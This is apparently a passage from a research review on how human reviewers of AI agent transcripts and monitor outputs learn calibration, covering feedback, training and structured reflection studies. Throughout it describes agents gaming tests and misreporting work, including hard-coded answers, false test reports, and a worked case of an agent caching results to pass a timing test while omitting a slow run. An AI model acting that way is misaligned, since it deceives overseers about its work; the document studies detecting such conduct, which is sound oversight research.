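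Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are failures, and flags 80. A colleague then checks every flag against the full logs.

| Reviewer's decision | Failures | Not failures | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 60 | 20 | The right answer for all 80 |
| Pass | 40 | 880 | Almost nothing |

The reviewer learns that 75% of the flags were right, which is useful for setting probabilities on future flags. But the reviewer's experience would have been identical if the 1,000 transcripts had contained 400 failures and the reviewer had flagged the same number, with 75% again right. In that case, the reviewer would have caught 15% of the failures instead of 60%, and 37% of the passed transcripts would have been failures instead of 4%.

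One-sided feedback can also change the reviewer's standard. Developers complain about false alarms they had to investigate, but missed failures usually draw no response. The reviewer may react by flagging only the clearest cases, say 30 failures and 3 sound transcripts. Now 91% of the flags are right, which looks like progress, but missed failures have risen from 40 to 70. The reviewer requires stronger evidence before flagging a transcript but is no better at telling failures from non-failures.

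Some missed failures come to light later, for example when a user complains. These are unlikely to be typical, just as the patients who return to a doctor are not a fair sample of everyone the doctor treated. A random sample of passed transcripts is more informative. A colleague who checked 100 of the 920 passes against the full logs would expect to find about 4 failures if the batch contained 100 in all, and about 37 if it contained 400. Teams may be reluctant to do these checks, since most will find nothing wrong.

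### How four kinds of judgment compare

Code review comes closest to weather forecasting. Whether a program works depends on its code, and running it with the right test often gives the answer in seconds. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with programmers in which a coding agent produced a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not have exposed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. A reviewer who doesn't think of that test gets quick, clear feedback that wrongly indicates the code is fine.

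When a model responds to a harmful request, the evaluator has to judge whether it complied and, if so, how much the answer would help someone do harm. The text usually shows whether the model complied, and evaluators can learn to recognise this fairly quickly. Judging how useful the answer would be is much harder to learn. A specialist may know the relevant cues, but evaluators won't test instructions for growing a pathogen by following them. Most of their feedback comes from the rubric and colleagues, so they mainly learn to agree with those.

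Evaluators can learn to recognise deception when they can check the agent's account against a record, such as a complete log in the billing case. But they can't look up whether the agent misreported its work deliberately, so they learn much less about that from experience. They also get most of their practice on easy cases, since METR found cheating easiest to recognise when a model described its own strategy.

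Cues to deception may also stop working once people act on them, as cues to future share prices do. If a developer trains a model on transcripts that reviewers flagged, the next version may no longer produce the phrases that reviewers relied on, even if the deception continues.

Slow harms, such as a chatbot making a lonely user more dependent on it over many months, meet neither condition well. The outcome arrives late, may never be recorded, and depends on much else in the user's life. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar difficulty for emergency physicians, who see the immediate result of a treatment but not its long-term consequences. Even if they did, later treatment and the patient's own behaviour would make those consequences hard to interpret.

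Evaluators will still have intuitions about slow harms. Kahneman and Klein describe how people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. An evaluator who has to judge whether a conversation will leave the user worse off in a year may instead be judging whether the replies sound clingy. The evaluator may be right about the tone, but confidence in that judgment shouldn't carry over to the prediction.

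Where cues are weak, simple statistical rules often do better than experts, largely because the rules apply the cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. But building such a rule requires a set of similar cases with measured outcomes, which are hard to collect for harms that develop slowly.

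### What survives a change of model

Valid cues have to be stable, and a new model may not behave like the one it replaces. Suppose a reviewer learns that a model tends to write "let me take a simpler approach" just before it hard-codes an answer. The next model may use the same phrase before an honest simplification, or may hard-code answers without comment. A complete log with no test command is a more durable sign that no test was run, because any model has to issue a command to run one.

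Frequent model replacement also limits how many examples a reviewer sees. If a developer replaces a model after two months, a reviewer who reads 30 transcripts each working day will read about 1,200. At the 1.8% rate of severe false reports in Transluce's data, about 22 of those will contain one. A reviewer who catches 60% of these, and gets feedback only on the transcripts they flag, will have about 13 confirmed examples in that time.

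Thirteen examples may be enough to learn what a distinctive failure looks like. Kahneman and Klein note that chess masters need thousands of hours of practice, but that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. But thirteen examples aren't enough to calibrate the reviewer's confidence in a cue. If the reviewer flagged 13 transcripts because of one phrase and 10 proved to be failures, the true failure rate among transcripts containing that phrase could be anywhere between about 50% and 92%.

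Pooling cases helps, because ten reviewers who share their confirmed examples have about 130 to learn from. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning and compare it with the way medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone. They also warn that groups can hold on to bad lessons, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries, so some members should keep trying to disprove the group's beliefs. For a review team, that would include testing old cues on each new model before relying on them.

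Automated monitors have the same problem. Kahneman and Klein say that algorithms are worth using only if changing conditions are unlikely to make them obsolete, and a monitor tuned on one model's transcripts may miss the next model's failures. People may have one advantage. Klein regards the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and this ability could help a reviewer with a new model even if their old cues don't.

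### Experiments with people who check AI work

Dissanayake and colleagues tested oversight on short programming tasks. In each of two rounds, 36 participants used a coding agent to write three Python functions. One function was correct, one had a defect that made it fail the supplied checks, and one had a silent defect but passed them. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed.

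They found and fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their average confidence on tasks with silent defects hardly changed, going from 4.17 out of 5 to 4.09. It was nearly as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it, and they rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 79% of the unresolved cases. The gap between confidence and performance narrowed only because performance improved. As when Kahneman assessed officer candidates, bad results on earlier cases did little to reduce confidence in new ones.

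These results probably exaggerate how overconfident the participants would be at work, because the agent's code was defective in two tasks out of three and the researchers designed the silent defects to look plausible. The improvement isn't clear evidence of greater skill, because one participant said that failing a task in the first round had made them suspect a trap in the questions and check more thoroughly.

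In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did more than run the required check, so lack of effort wasn't the main reason for the misses. But in 23 of those 65, the extra checking was generic, such as running an existing example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of these they looked at it and didn't see what it meant. In the second round, participants checked about as often as in the first but were much more likely to recognise the defect.

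Participants with more programming knowledge did better. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success, perhaps because people who delegate work to agents rarely hear about the defects they miss. However, participants rated their own experience, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

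Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own tasks, because people who generally gave high ratings were no more thorough than people who gave low ones. Review forms could ask about thoroughness as well as confidence, and whoever reads them could compare each answer with that reviewer's usual one.

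Noticing one failure may also have made participants more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had the intervening task, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied people whose job was closer to an evaluator's. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects of quality. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29%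 of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

These rates give a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7. The experts could tell bad scores from good ones to some extent, but they needed a lot of evidence before they objected. They caught only 44% of the planted errors partly because their ability was limited and partly because they were reluctant to disagree. With the same ability and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors, but they would also have objected to about 29% of the sound scores.

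The study also contains a clear case of fractionated expertise. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored it, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. Their teaching experience had not prepared them to check the biology. The AI judge caught the mistake. A weakness of the study is that one researcher set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments. However, detection was about equally good when the team used the experts' own blind ratings as the reference.

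Unlike those two experiments, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed people through weeks of the same work. Its 25 annotators labelled AI-written dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 more over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

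All the groups became more certain, with average certainty rising from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and the time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9. Agreement barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic with the same scale as kappa, went from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. The average number of possible consequences the experts described for each attempt at influence rose from 2.3 to 3.3, while the non-experts' average hardly changed. The exercise may have helped mainly people who already had relevant knowledge, though all the annotators also attended a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues.

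The dialogues had no known right answers, so nobody can say whether the annotators became more accurate or better calibrated. As indirect evidence that the labels improved, the researchers report that language models did slightly better when they learned from the later labels than from the earlier ones. But the test measured how well the models matched labels that the same annotators had given during the two weeks in between, so the later labels may have helped because they were more like those labels, not because they were more accurate. Most of the annotators interviewed said that their judgments had moved from moderate ratings towards more extreme, high-confidence ones. If their accuracy did not rise as well, a month of practice made their calibration worse.

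## Which kinds of feedback improve calibration?

The annotators who became more certain over weeks of labelling never learned whether they were right, because their dialogues had no known answers. A team that has known answers can choose among three kinds of feedback for its evaluators. Outcome feedback gives the right answer after each judgment. Calibration feedback shows, over many judgments, how often the evaluator was right at each level of stated certainty. Explanatory feedback gives the reasons an answer is right.

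In the billing case, a reviewer given explanatory feedback would learn that the complete log contains no test command. Calibration feedback needs more cases. For example, the reviewer might learn that 28 of their last 40 verdicts at 90% confidence were right.

Researchers don't name these kinds of feedback consistently. Many psychologists use "performance feedback" to mean calibration feedback, while some medical researchers use it to mean telling people whether each answer was right. Studies whose results seem to conflict may therefore have tested different kinds of feedback.

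### What one outcome can show

A single outcome is weak evidence about an evaluator's calibration. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a transcript contains a failure, and it contains none. A perfectly calibrated evaluator would also be wrong on about one in ten such judgments. A correct verdict would be equally weak evidence, because it would be unsurprising whether the evaluator's 90% judgments were right 70% or 99% of the time. An evaluator who lowered their confidence after every error and raised it after every success would mostly be reacting to chance.

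Ten judgments made with 90% confidence are more informative. If seven prove correct, the best estimate of the evaluator's accuracy at that confidence level is 70%. A calibrated evaluator would get seven or fewer right only about 7% of the time, which is reason to suspect overconfidence, though not proof. In the earlier worked example, 14 of 20 flags were correct, which is also 70%, but a calibrated evaluator would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

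In principle, outcome feedback on all ten judgments gives an evaluator the same information as calibration feedback. But the evaluator would have to remember how sure they had been each time and do the counting that calibration feedback does for them, and the ten judgments may be scattered among 200 others over several weeks.

Like a statistical correction, calibration feedback should reduce calibration error without changing resolution. Explanatory feedback should improve resolution but not calibration, since it supplies cues but no information about one's confidence.

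Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, used art history to compare the effects of calibration feedback and information about the subject. Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. Information about the subject improved resolution but made people more overconfident. Teaching reviewers the signs of a false test report could likewise make them better at recognising one but more overconfident, so a team should measure calibration again after any such lesson.

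Telling people how good their resolution is doesn't seem to improve it. People can learn that they separate cases badly without learning what to look for. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions. According to Stone and Opel, those who received calibration feedback became better calibrated, mainly by becoming less overconfident, while those who received resolution feedback did not improve on any measure.

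### What training has achieved

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 training sessions, each with 200 judgments on two-choice general knowledge questions. After each session, participants saw their calibration curve and scores and discussed them for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

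The gains in calibration carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so a team that trains its reviewers on trivia questions should not assume that they will be calibrated on transcripts.

The Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast geopolitical events over several years, is closer to evaluation work because its questions had no answers to look up. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that training reduced overconfidence among its forecasters. But Kelly and Mandel, reviewing earlier research in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, point out that the training combined feedback with other instruction. The result therefore can't show how much the feedback contributed, and it concerns only geopolitical forecasts.

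In a study published in 2024, Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and includes 200 practice questions, with both outcome and calibration feedback. It also teaches analysts to compare each answer with a bet. If they say they are 90% sure but would rather bet on a wheel that wins 90% of the time than on their answer, they are less than 90% sure.

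Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. They also estimated 20 city populations, giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were too narrow at first, a form of overconfidence, but were better calibrated after the course. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were underconfident at first and became more so. Improvement on one task was uncorrelated with improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general rather than better at judging what they knew. The study had no comparison group, and it can't show how long the change lasted because most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course.

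Lowering confidence in every verdict can make calibration worse. The evaluator described earlier was 90% confident in every verdict, and was right on 70% of 20 flags and 95% of 80 passes. If a course persuades this evaluator to write 80% every time, the flags become less overconfident but the passes become more underconfident, and the calibration error doubles from 0.010 to 0.020. Separate feedback on flags and passes would avoid this.

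Brief training has a mixed record. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice trained business students for less than 30 minutes and had 153 students make 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence, but the study was exploratory and its comparison relied on statistical matching.

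In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) tested feedback based on a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. They hoped it would replace intensive sessions led by experienced facilitators, but it did not improve calibration in either of two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants. Both were much larger than most studies of calibration training, so small samples are unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. Scores also share some of the weakness of outcome feedback, since a low score may reflect either overconfidence or bad luck.

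Feedback that summarises many judgments can also fail. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict, from five cues, whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, more often than they were, but they seldom did. Neither outcome feedback nor ordinary calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. An enhanced form of calibration feedback reduced it and made them rely more on the equation. Overconfident evaluators may similarly neglect a useful monitor, so better calibration could improve their verdicts as well as their probabilities.

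The evidence on whether outcome feedback alone improves calibration is more mixed than summaries suggest. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites Baranski and Petrusic (1994) for the view that it does not. Kelly and Mandel's review lists several studies in which it did, including one where adding calibration feedback brought no further benefit. In another study they list, people overcorrected and became underconfident, and in another, outcome feedback contributed to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning an answer that one had already known it. A reviewer who writes down a probability before seeing the answer at least has a record of what they believed.

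Feedback does not always improve task performance. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. They studied task performance in general, not calibration, but their finding is a reason to test a feedback scheme before relying on it.

### Better diagnosis or better calibration?

A medical trial seems to contradict the doubts about outcome feedback. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five diagnoses, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. One group got no feedback, a second learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third got the correct diagnosis with an explanation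 of how to recognise it. Immediately afterwards, all the groups diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

The researchers measured calibration with R², which here shows how closely confidence and accuracy go together, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect straight line). The table gives the results on the new X-rays, with confidence converted to a percentage.

| Feedback | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | R² |
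|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 points | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 point | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 points | 0.19 |

Overconfidence disappeared in both groups of interns that got feedback because their accuracy was 16 to 19 points higher than that of the group without feedback. Their confidence was also six points higher, so they had not become more cautious. If their accuracy had stayed at 49%, they would have been overconfident by about 15 points, nearly twice as much as the interns who got no feedback.

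R² is also a poor measure of calibration, because it would be a perfect 1 even if every intern's confidence were exactly 30 points higher than their accuracy. The differences in R² are unreliable too. If each point behind the figure is one intern, groups of this size would show a difference as large as that between 0.05 and 0.19 by chance more than a quarter of the time.

The trial is therefore good evidence that feedback improved interns' diagnoses, but weak evidence that it taught them to judge their own certainty. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of the two explains the better calibration. The trial doesn't contradict the earlier null results, which concern whether people learn to match their confidence to their accuracy.

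Stone and Opel describe a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people who had studied samples of European and American handwriting could tell the two apart 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people who had not. The trained group was also better calibrated, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed this to the hard–easy effect, since training had made the questions easier.

Feedback helped less in a trial that gave doctors harder cases. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), 69 residents in general practice diagnosed 12 written cases. After each case, half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis beside their own. Accuracy was 43% with feedback and 42% without, and calibration did not differ significantly. Residents who got feedback were slightly less confident overall, but their confidence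 fell most on cases they had diagnosed correctly. They were more underconfident than the other residents on those cases, and about as overconfident on the cases they got wrong. This pattern comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs confirmation.

The two trials may have had different results because the X-rays showed the same five conditions repeatedly, while the written cases described 12 different conditions, one each. An intern who learned what a collapsed lung looked like could use that on later images, but knowing that the last patient had scarlet fever didn't help diagnose the next one's back pain. Similarly, feedback on 20 false test reports could help reviewers with the 21st, but feedback on 20 unrelated failures may mainly make them doubt themselves.

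An earlier trial by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback improved doctors' calibration, but its cases were easy. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have noticed they were usually right and settled on high confidence without judging each case separately. That approach would leave them overconfident on hard cases. In Staal and colleagues' trial, interns' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on difficult X-rays, whatever feedback they had received, though the test included only two of these.

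### Borrowing an AI's caution

Evaluators increasingly see an AI monitor's probability estimate beside each transcript. If the AI's uncertainty reflects how hard the case is, people might learn from it without a teacher. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested this with 300 novices who judged white blood cells.

After studying 40 examples, the novices judged 100 cells and learned the true type of each. They then judged another 100, and after each one saw a prediction from an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Finally they judged cells with no AI and no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions in one of three forms:

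- the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for a system that was right so often
- corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy, and were therefore below 10% or above 90% for more than four in five cells
- a bare verdict, "blast" (the type associated with cancer) or "non-blast", with no probability.

Only the overcautious probabilities improved calibration. In the group that received them, the average calibration error fell by about 0.02, to 0.041, in the test without the AI. In the other groups, it stayed at about 0.065. Every group had also learned the true type of 100 cells at the start, but this outcome feedback had not corrected their overconfidence, although the experiment had no group without it for comparison.

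The group that improved still gave probabilities that were too extreme. Based on their average slope, when they gave a cell a 90% chance of being cancer-associated, it was that type about 77% of the time, up from about 65% before. Their resolution rose slightly, but not reliably more than in the other groups.

The researchers also checked whether these novices had learned which cells deserved more caution. They corrected each person's probabilities for overall extremity, to cancel out any uniform lowering of confidence, then measured how well the corrected probabilities separated the two cell types. On this measure, the improved group had gained no more than the others. It had adopted the AI's general level of caution but had not learned from the AI which cells were hard.

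This explains why the more accurate display failed to teach people calibration. An AI that is right 94% of the time should usually be very confident, but a novice who is right about 70% of the time should not. A reviewer who works with a strong, well-calibrated monitor could become as confident as the monitor without becoming as accurate. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites a 2025 study in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's average confidence, which made the overconfident majority worse calibrated.

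A team could show reviewers toned-down probabilities during training, provided it told them it was doing so and kept the real probabilities available. The method would suit only people whose judgments are too extreme, and would probably hurt people like Kelly and Mandel's underconfident analysts. Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts, because the novices were trained and tested in the same session, which averaged just under an hour. They also judged only one kind of image.

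### Learning how far to trust an AI

A reviewer who uses an AI monitor also has to learn how its stated probabilities relate to its accuracy. Outcome feedback can work well for this. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was. The colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

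Participants had 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, their judgments were 55% correct in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. They did equally well with an underconfident AI. Reversed confidence, where the AI was more often right when it sounded less sure, was much harder. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

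This task was easier than calibrating one's own judgment. The AI's confidence was on the screen each time, so nobody had to remember it, and every outcome helped people learn the same simple rule. The AI's confidence was also unusually informative, since someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. A real monitor's scores would be noisier, and feedback on them would often arrive late or never.

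Without feedback, people may not adjust at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In one experiment with 420 students, the researchers instructed the model to argue for either the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given and felt very sure of.

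When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had given four right arguments in a row changed their minds 67% of the time, and the model that had given four wrong ones did so 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain.

Feedback also misled some of the students. The 67% had learned from four correct answers that the model was reliable, and it then led them to abandon a correct answer of their own. Four successes are a short record, and they did not show how the model would behave on the fifth question. A reviewer who has confirmed a monitor's verdict on several easy transcripts could make the same mistake with a harder one.

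In an earlier experiment of the same kind, students without feedback still judged the reliably incorrect model wrong more often than the reliably correct one, but this did not affect how often either model persuaded them in the final conversation. They also resisted false arguments better when they were confident of their own answer. A reviewer who knows the subject may therefore notice some of a monitor's mistakes, but this does not replace checking a sample of its verdicts against known answers.

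People's stated confidence in an AI may not change even when they get feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that it would be right in future. Their estimate did not change in 67% of trials.

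On average, people changed their numbers by about half the amount given by a standard statistical calculation. When they did change a number, the change averaged about 95% of the calculated amount. So people mostly left the number alone and occasionally moved it a lot, especially when the outcome was far from what they had expected. Biswas and colleagues warn that the 95% figure does not show near-ideal learning, because it excludes every case where the number stayed the same.

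Some of this failure to move the slider is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer has seen a monitor get eight of ten verdicts right and puts its reliability at 80%. One more success should raise that to 82%, and one failure should lower it to 73%. Many people would not bother to move a slider by two points, although their belief might have shifted slightly. But small changes add up. By the end of a task, the estimates of people who never moved the slider were an average of 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else, although the two groups had started out almost equally far off.

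Biswas and colleagues suggest testing summaries of an AI's cumulative performance. These would help reviewers calibrate their trust in a monitor, much as calibration feedback helps them calibrate their trust in themselves. For example, a reviewer might see that 31 of the monitor's last 50 flags were right, instead of seeing 50 separate results. The summary would be most useful if it also reported high-confidence flags separately. Where failures are rare, collecting 50 checked flags could take some time.

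## What does structured reflection add?

Calibration feedback depends on checked answers, and nobody checks most transcripts. But a reviewer can still use structured reflection, which means examining a first judgment before submitting it by going back through the evidence in a fixed order. Medical researchers have tested this for about 15 years, mostly to see whether it makes diagnoses more accurate. They have paid much less attention to whether it helps doctors judge how certain they should be.

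### During the case and after it

The philosopher Donald Schön linked reflection to professional work in his 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*. As Mamede and Schmidt (2023) recount in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, he thought that professionals solve routine problems by intuition and begin to reflect when something doesn't fit. A doctor might notice, for example, that examination results don't match the suspected disease. Schön distinguished reflection-in-action, which is rethinking a problem while still working on it, from reflection-on-action, which is looking back at a finished case for lessons.

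A reviewer has to reflect during a case to change its verdict, since reflecting afterwards can only improve later verdicts. But if reflection starts with surprise, as Schön's account has it, a reviewer who is completely fooled by a transcript won't reflect at all. A fixed procedure avoids this problem because the reviewer follows it whether or not anything seems wrong.

### The procedure on one transcript

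Mamede and Schmidt developed such a procedure for doctors and called it deliberate reflection. It has six steps:

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if the diagnosis were right, but are not.
5. Assume the first diagnosis is wrong, write down an alternative, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it and for any further alternatives.
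6. Rank all the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

In one example, a medical student reads about a 48-year-old man with sudden attacks of breathlessness and first thinks of asthma. The wheezing supports this, but the man has no history of allergy. The student would also expect him to take longer to breathe out, but the case notes don't mention this. After considering two other diseases in the same way, the student still ranks asthma first.

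The steps transfer easily to an agent's transcript. In an invented case, a company asks an agent to cut a sales report's load time from nine seconds to under two. The agent rewrites some database queries, which saves about a second. It then adds a cache, which stores each finished report so the software can reuse it next time. The agent runs the company's timing script twice and gets 7.9 seconds, then 0.3. Its last message is "The report now loads in 0.3 seconds."

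The reviewer's first thought, with 80% confidence, is that the agent gamed the timing test. The completed form looks like this:

| Explanation | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gamed the test | The script requests the same report each time, so a cache makes it look fast | Caching is a normal technique, and a comment in the code describes it openly | A command that opens the script to see what it requests |
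| The agent made a real improvement but reported it misleadingly | The agent saw the 7.9-second result and left it out of its message | The code comment says that only repeat requests are faster | Any sign that users request the same report twice |
| The agent succeeded and reported it fairly | The second run met the target | The first run did not | A warning in the message that first requests are still slow |

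The reviewer now puts the probability of a misleading report at 60%, gaming at 25% and fair success at 15%. The chance of some failure is 85%, close to the original 80%, but the reviewer has changed their mind about which failure is more likely. Doctors rank the diagnoses in the last step, but an evaluator should write down probabilities, because a team can't score a ranking for calibration.

The column for absent findings is also a list of things to look for. The reviewer could search the task description for the timing script. If the company had pasted the script there, the agent would not have needed to open it, so the missing command would no longer be evidence against gaming. Absent findings also mean little when the record has gaps, as it did in the billing case.

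### Sixty-one students and twelve skin conditions

Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) tested the procedure's effect on calibration in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*. Sixty-one final-year medical students in Brazil had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 pictures of skin conditions and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For the next three and a half minutes, 33 of them reflected on the case, while the other 28 searched a puzzle for unrelated medical terms. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and confidence rating.

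The reflection group listed findings for and against the first diagnosis and two alternatives. They did not list findings that were expected but absent, so the experiment tested a shortened version of the procedure.

| | Puzzle group | Reflection group |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnoses correct | 40.5% | 46.0% |
| Final diagnoses correct | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Final confidence | 58.9% | 64.3% |
| Final confidence minus accuracy | +20 points | +15 points |

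Reflection improved accuracy, but by less than the 11-point difference in final diagnoses, because the reflection group had started more than five points ahead of the puzzle group. Its accuracy rose by 3.8 points, less than half a case per student, while the puzzle group's fell by 2.1. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference between the two changes (p = 0.02). But Costa Filho and colleagues assigned whole classes to one condition or the other, so differences between classes could have contributed.

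Confidence was slightly higher in the reflection group, but the difference was well within what chance could produce, as was the difference in overconfidence. As with the interns who got feedback on X-rays, any improvement in calibration came from better diagnoses rather than from greater caution. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on calibration.

The average also combines errors in opposite directions. On the six pictures the students found easiest, the reflection group was underconfident by 8 points. On the six hardest, it was overconfident by 37, about the same as the puzzle group. Its accuracy fell by 54 points from the easy pictures to the hard ones, but its confidence fell by only 10. Some of this is the hard–easy effect, because the researchers used the students' own results to classify pictures as easy or hard. Still, nothing suggests that reflection taught the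 students to recognise which of their answers were doubtful.

### Successes and failures elsewhere

Reflection has improved diagnosis in many other experiments. In *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies. Guided reflection was the only method with enough sound evidence for a meta-analysis. Its average effect size was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52), which is usually considered small to moderate.

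In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) found that reflection helped doctors with complex cases but made no difference on simple ones, where their first impressions were already good. A review team that required the full reflection form for every transcript would therefore spend much of its time on cases where the form changes nothing.

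Reflection can also undo the influence of something a doctor has recently seen. In one experiment that Mamede and Schmidt describe, residents read a Wikipedia page about Legionnaires' disease or Q fever in the morning. In the afternoon, they were more likely to misdiagnose diseases with similar symptoms, but reflection brought their accuracy back to normal. Reviewers may face a similar risk on the day a colleague circulates a striking example of an agent faking its test results.

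But some experiments have found no benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) gave 186 students four written cases to diagnose. A control group wrote down a first impression, and two other groups worked through a reflection form that asked for either two or six alternative diagnoses. Final diagnoses were correct 47% of the time in the control group, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six, differences that chance could explain.

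The students who reflected listed the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases, but they often chose a different one. They changed 70 diagnoses between right and wrong, and 40 of those changes were from right to wrong. Confidence did not change significantly. Lambe and colleagues had also worried that people who struggled to think of six alternatives would conclude that there were few good ones and become surer of their first answer. They found no sign of this, although students with the long form listed only three alternatives on average.

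Ilgen and colleagues also got a null result in a study of almost 400 clinicians. Mamede and Schmidt object that these clinicians had to name three diagnoses at the start, so they had little chance to discover a new one by confronting the evidence against the first. That may explain Ilgen's result but not Lambe's, because Lambe's students began with a single diagnosis. Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already reason step by step, so the form adds little for them. But the Brazilian students improved, so this can't be true of students in general.

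### Reasons against one's own answer

A simpler exercise, writing down reasons why an answer might be wrong, has better evidence for improving calibration. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that it made people better calibrated and less overconfident. Writing down supporting reasons did not help. Charles Lord and colleagues reported in 1984 that a related strategy, "consider the opposite", reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

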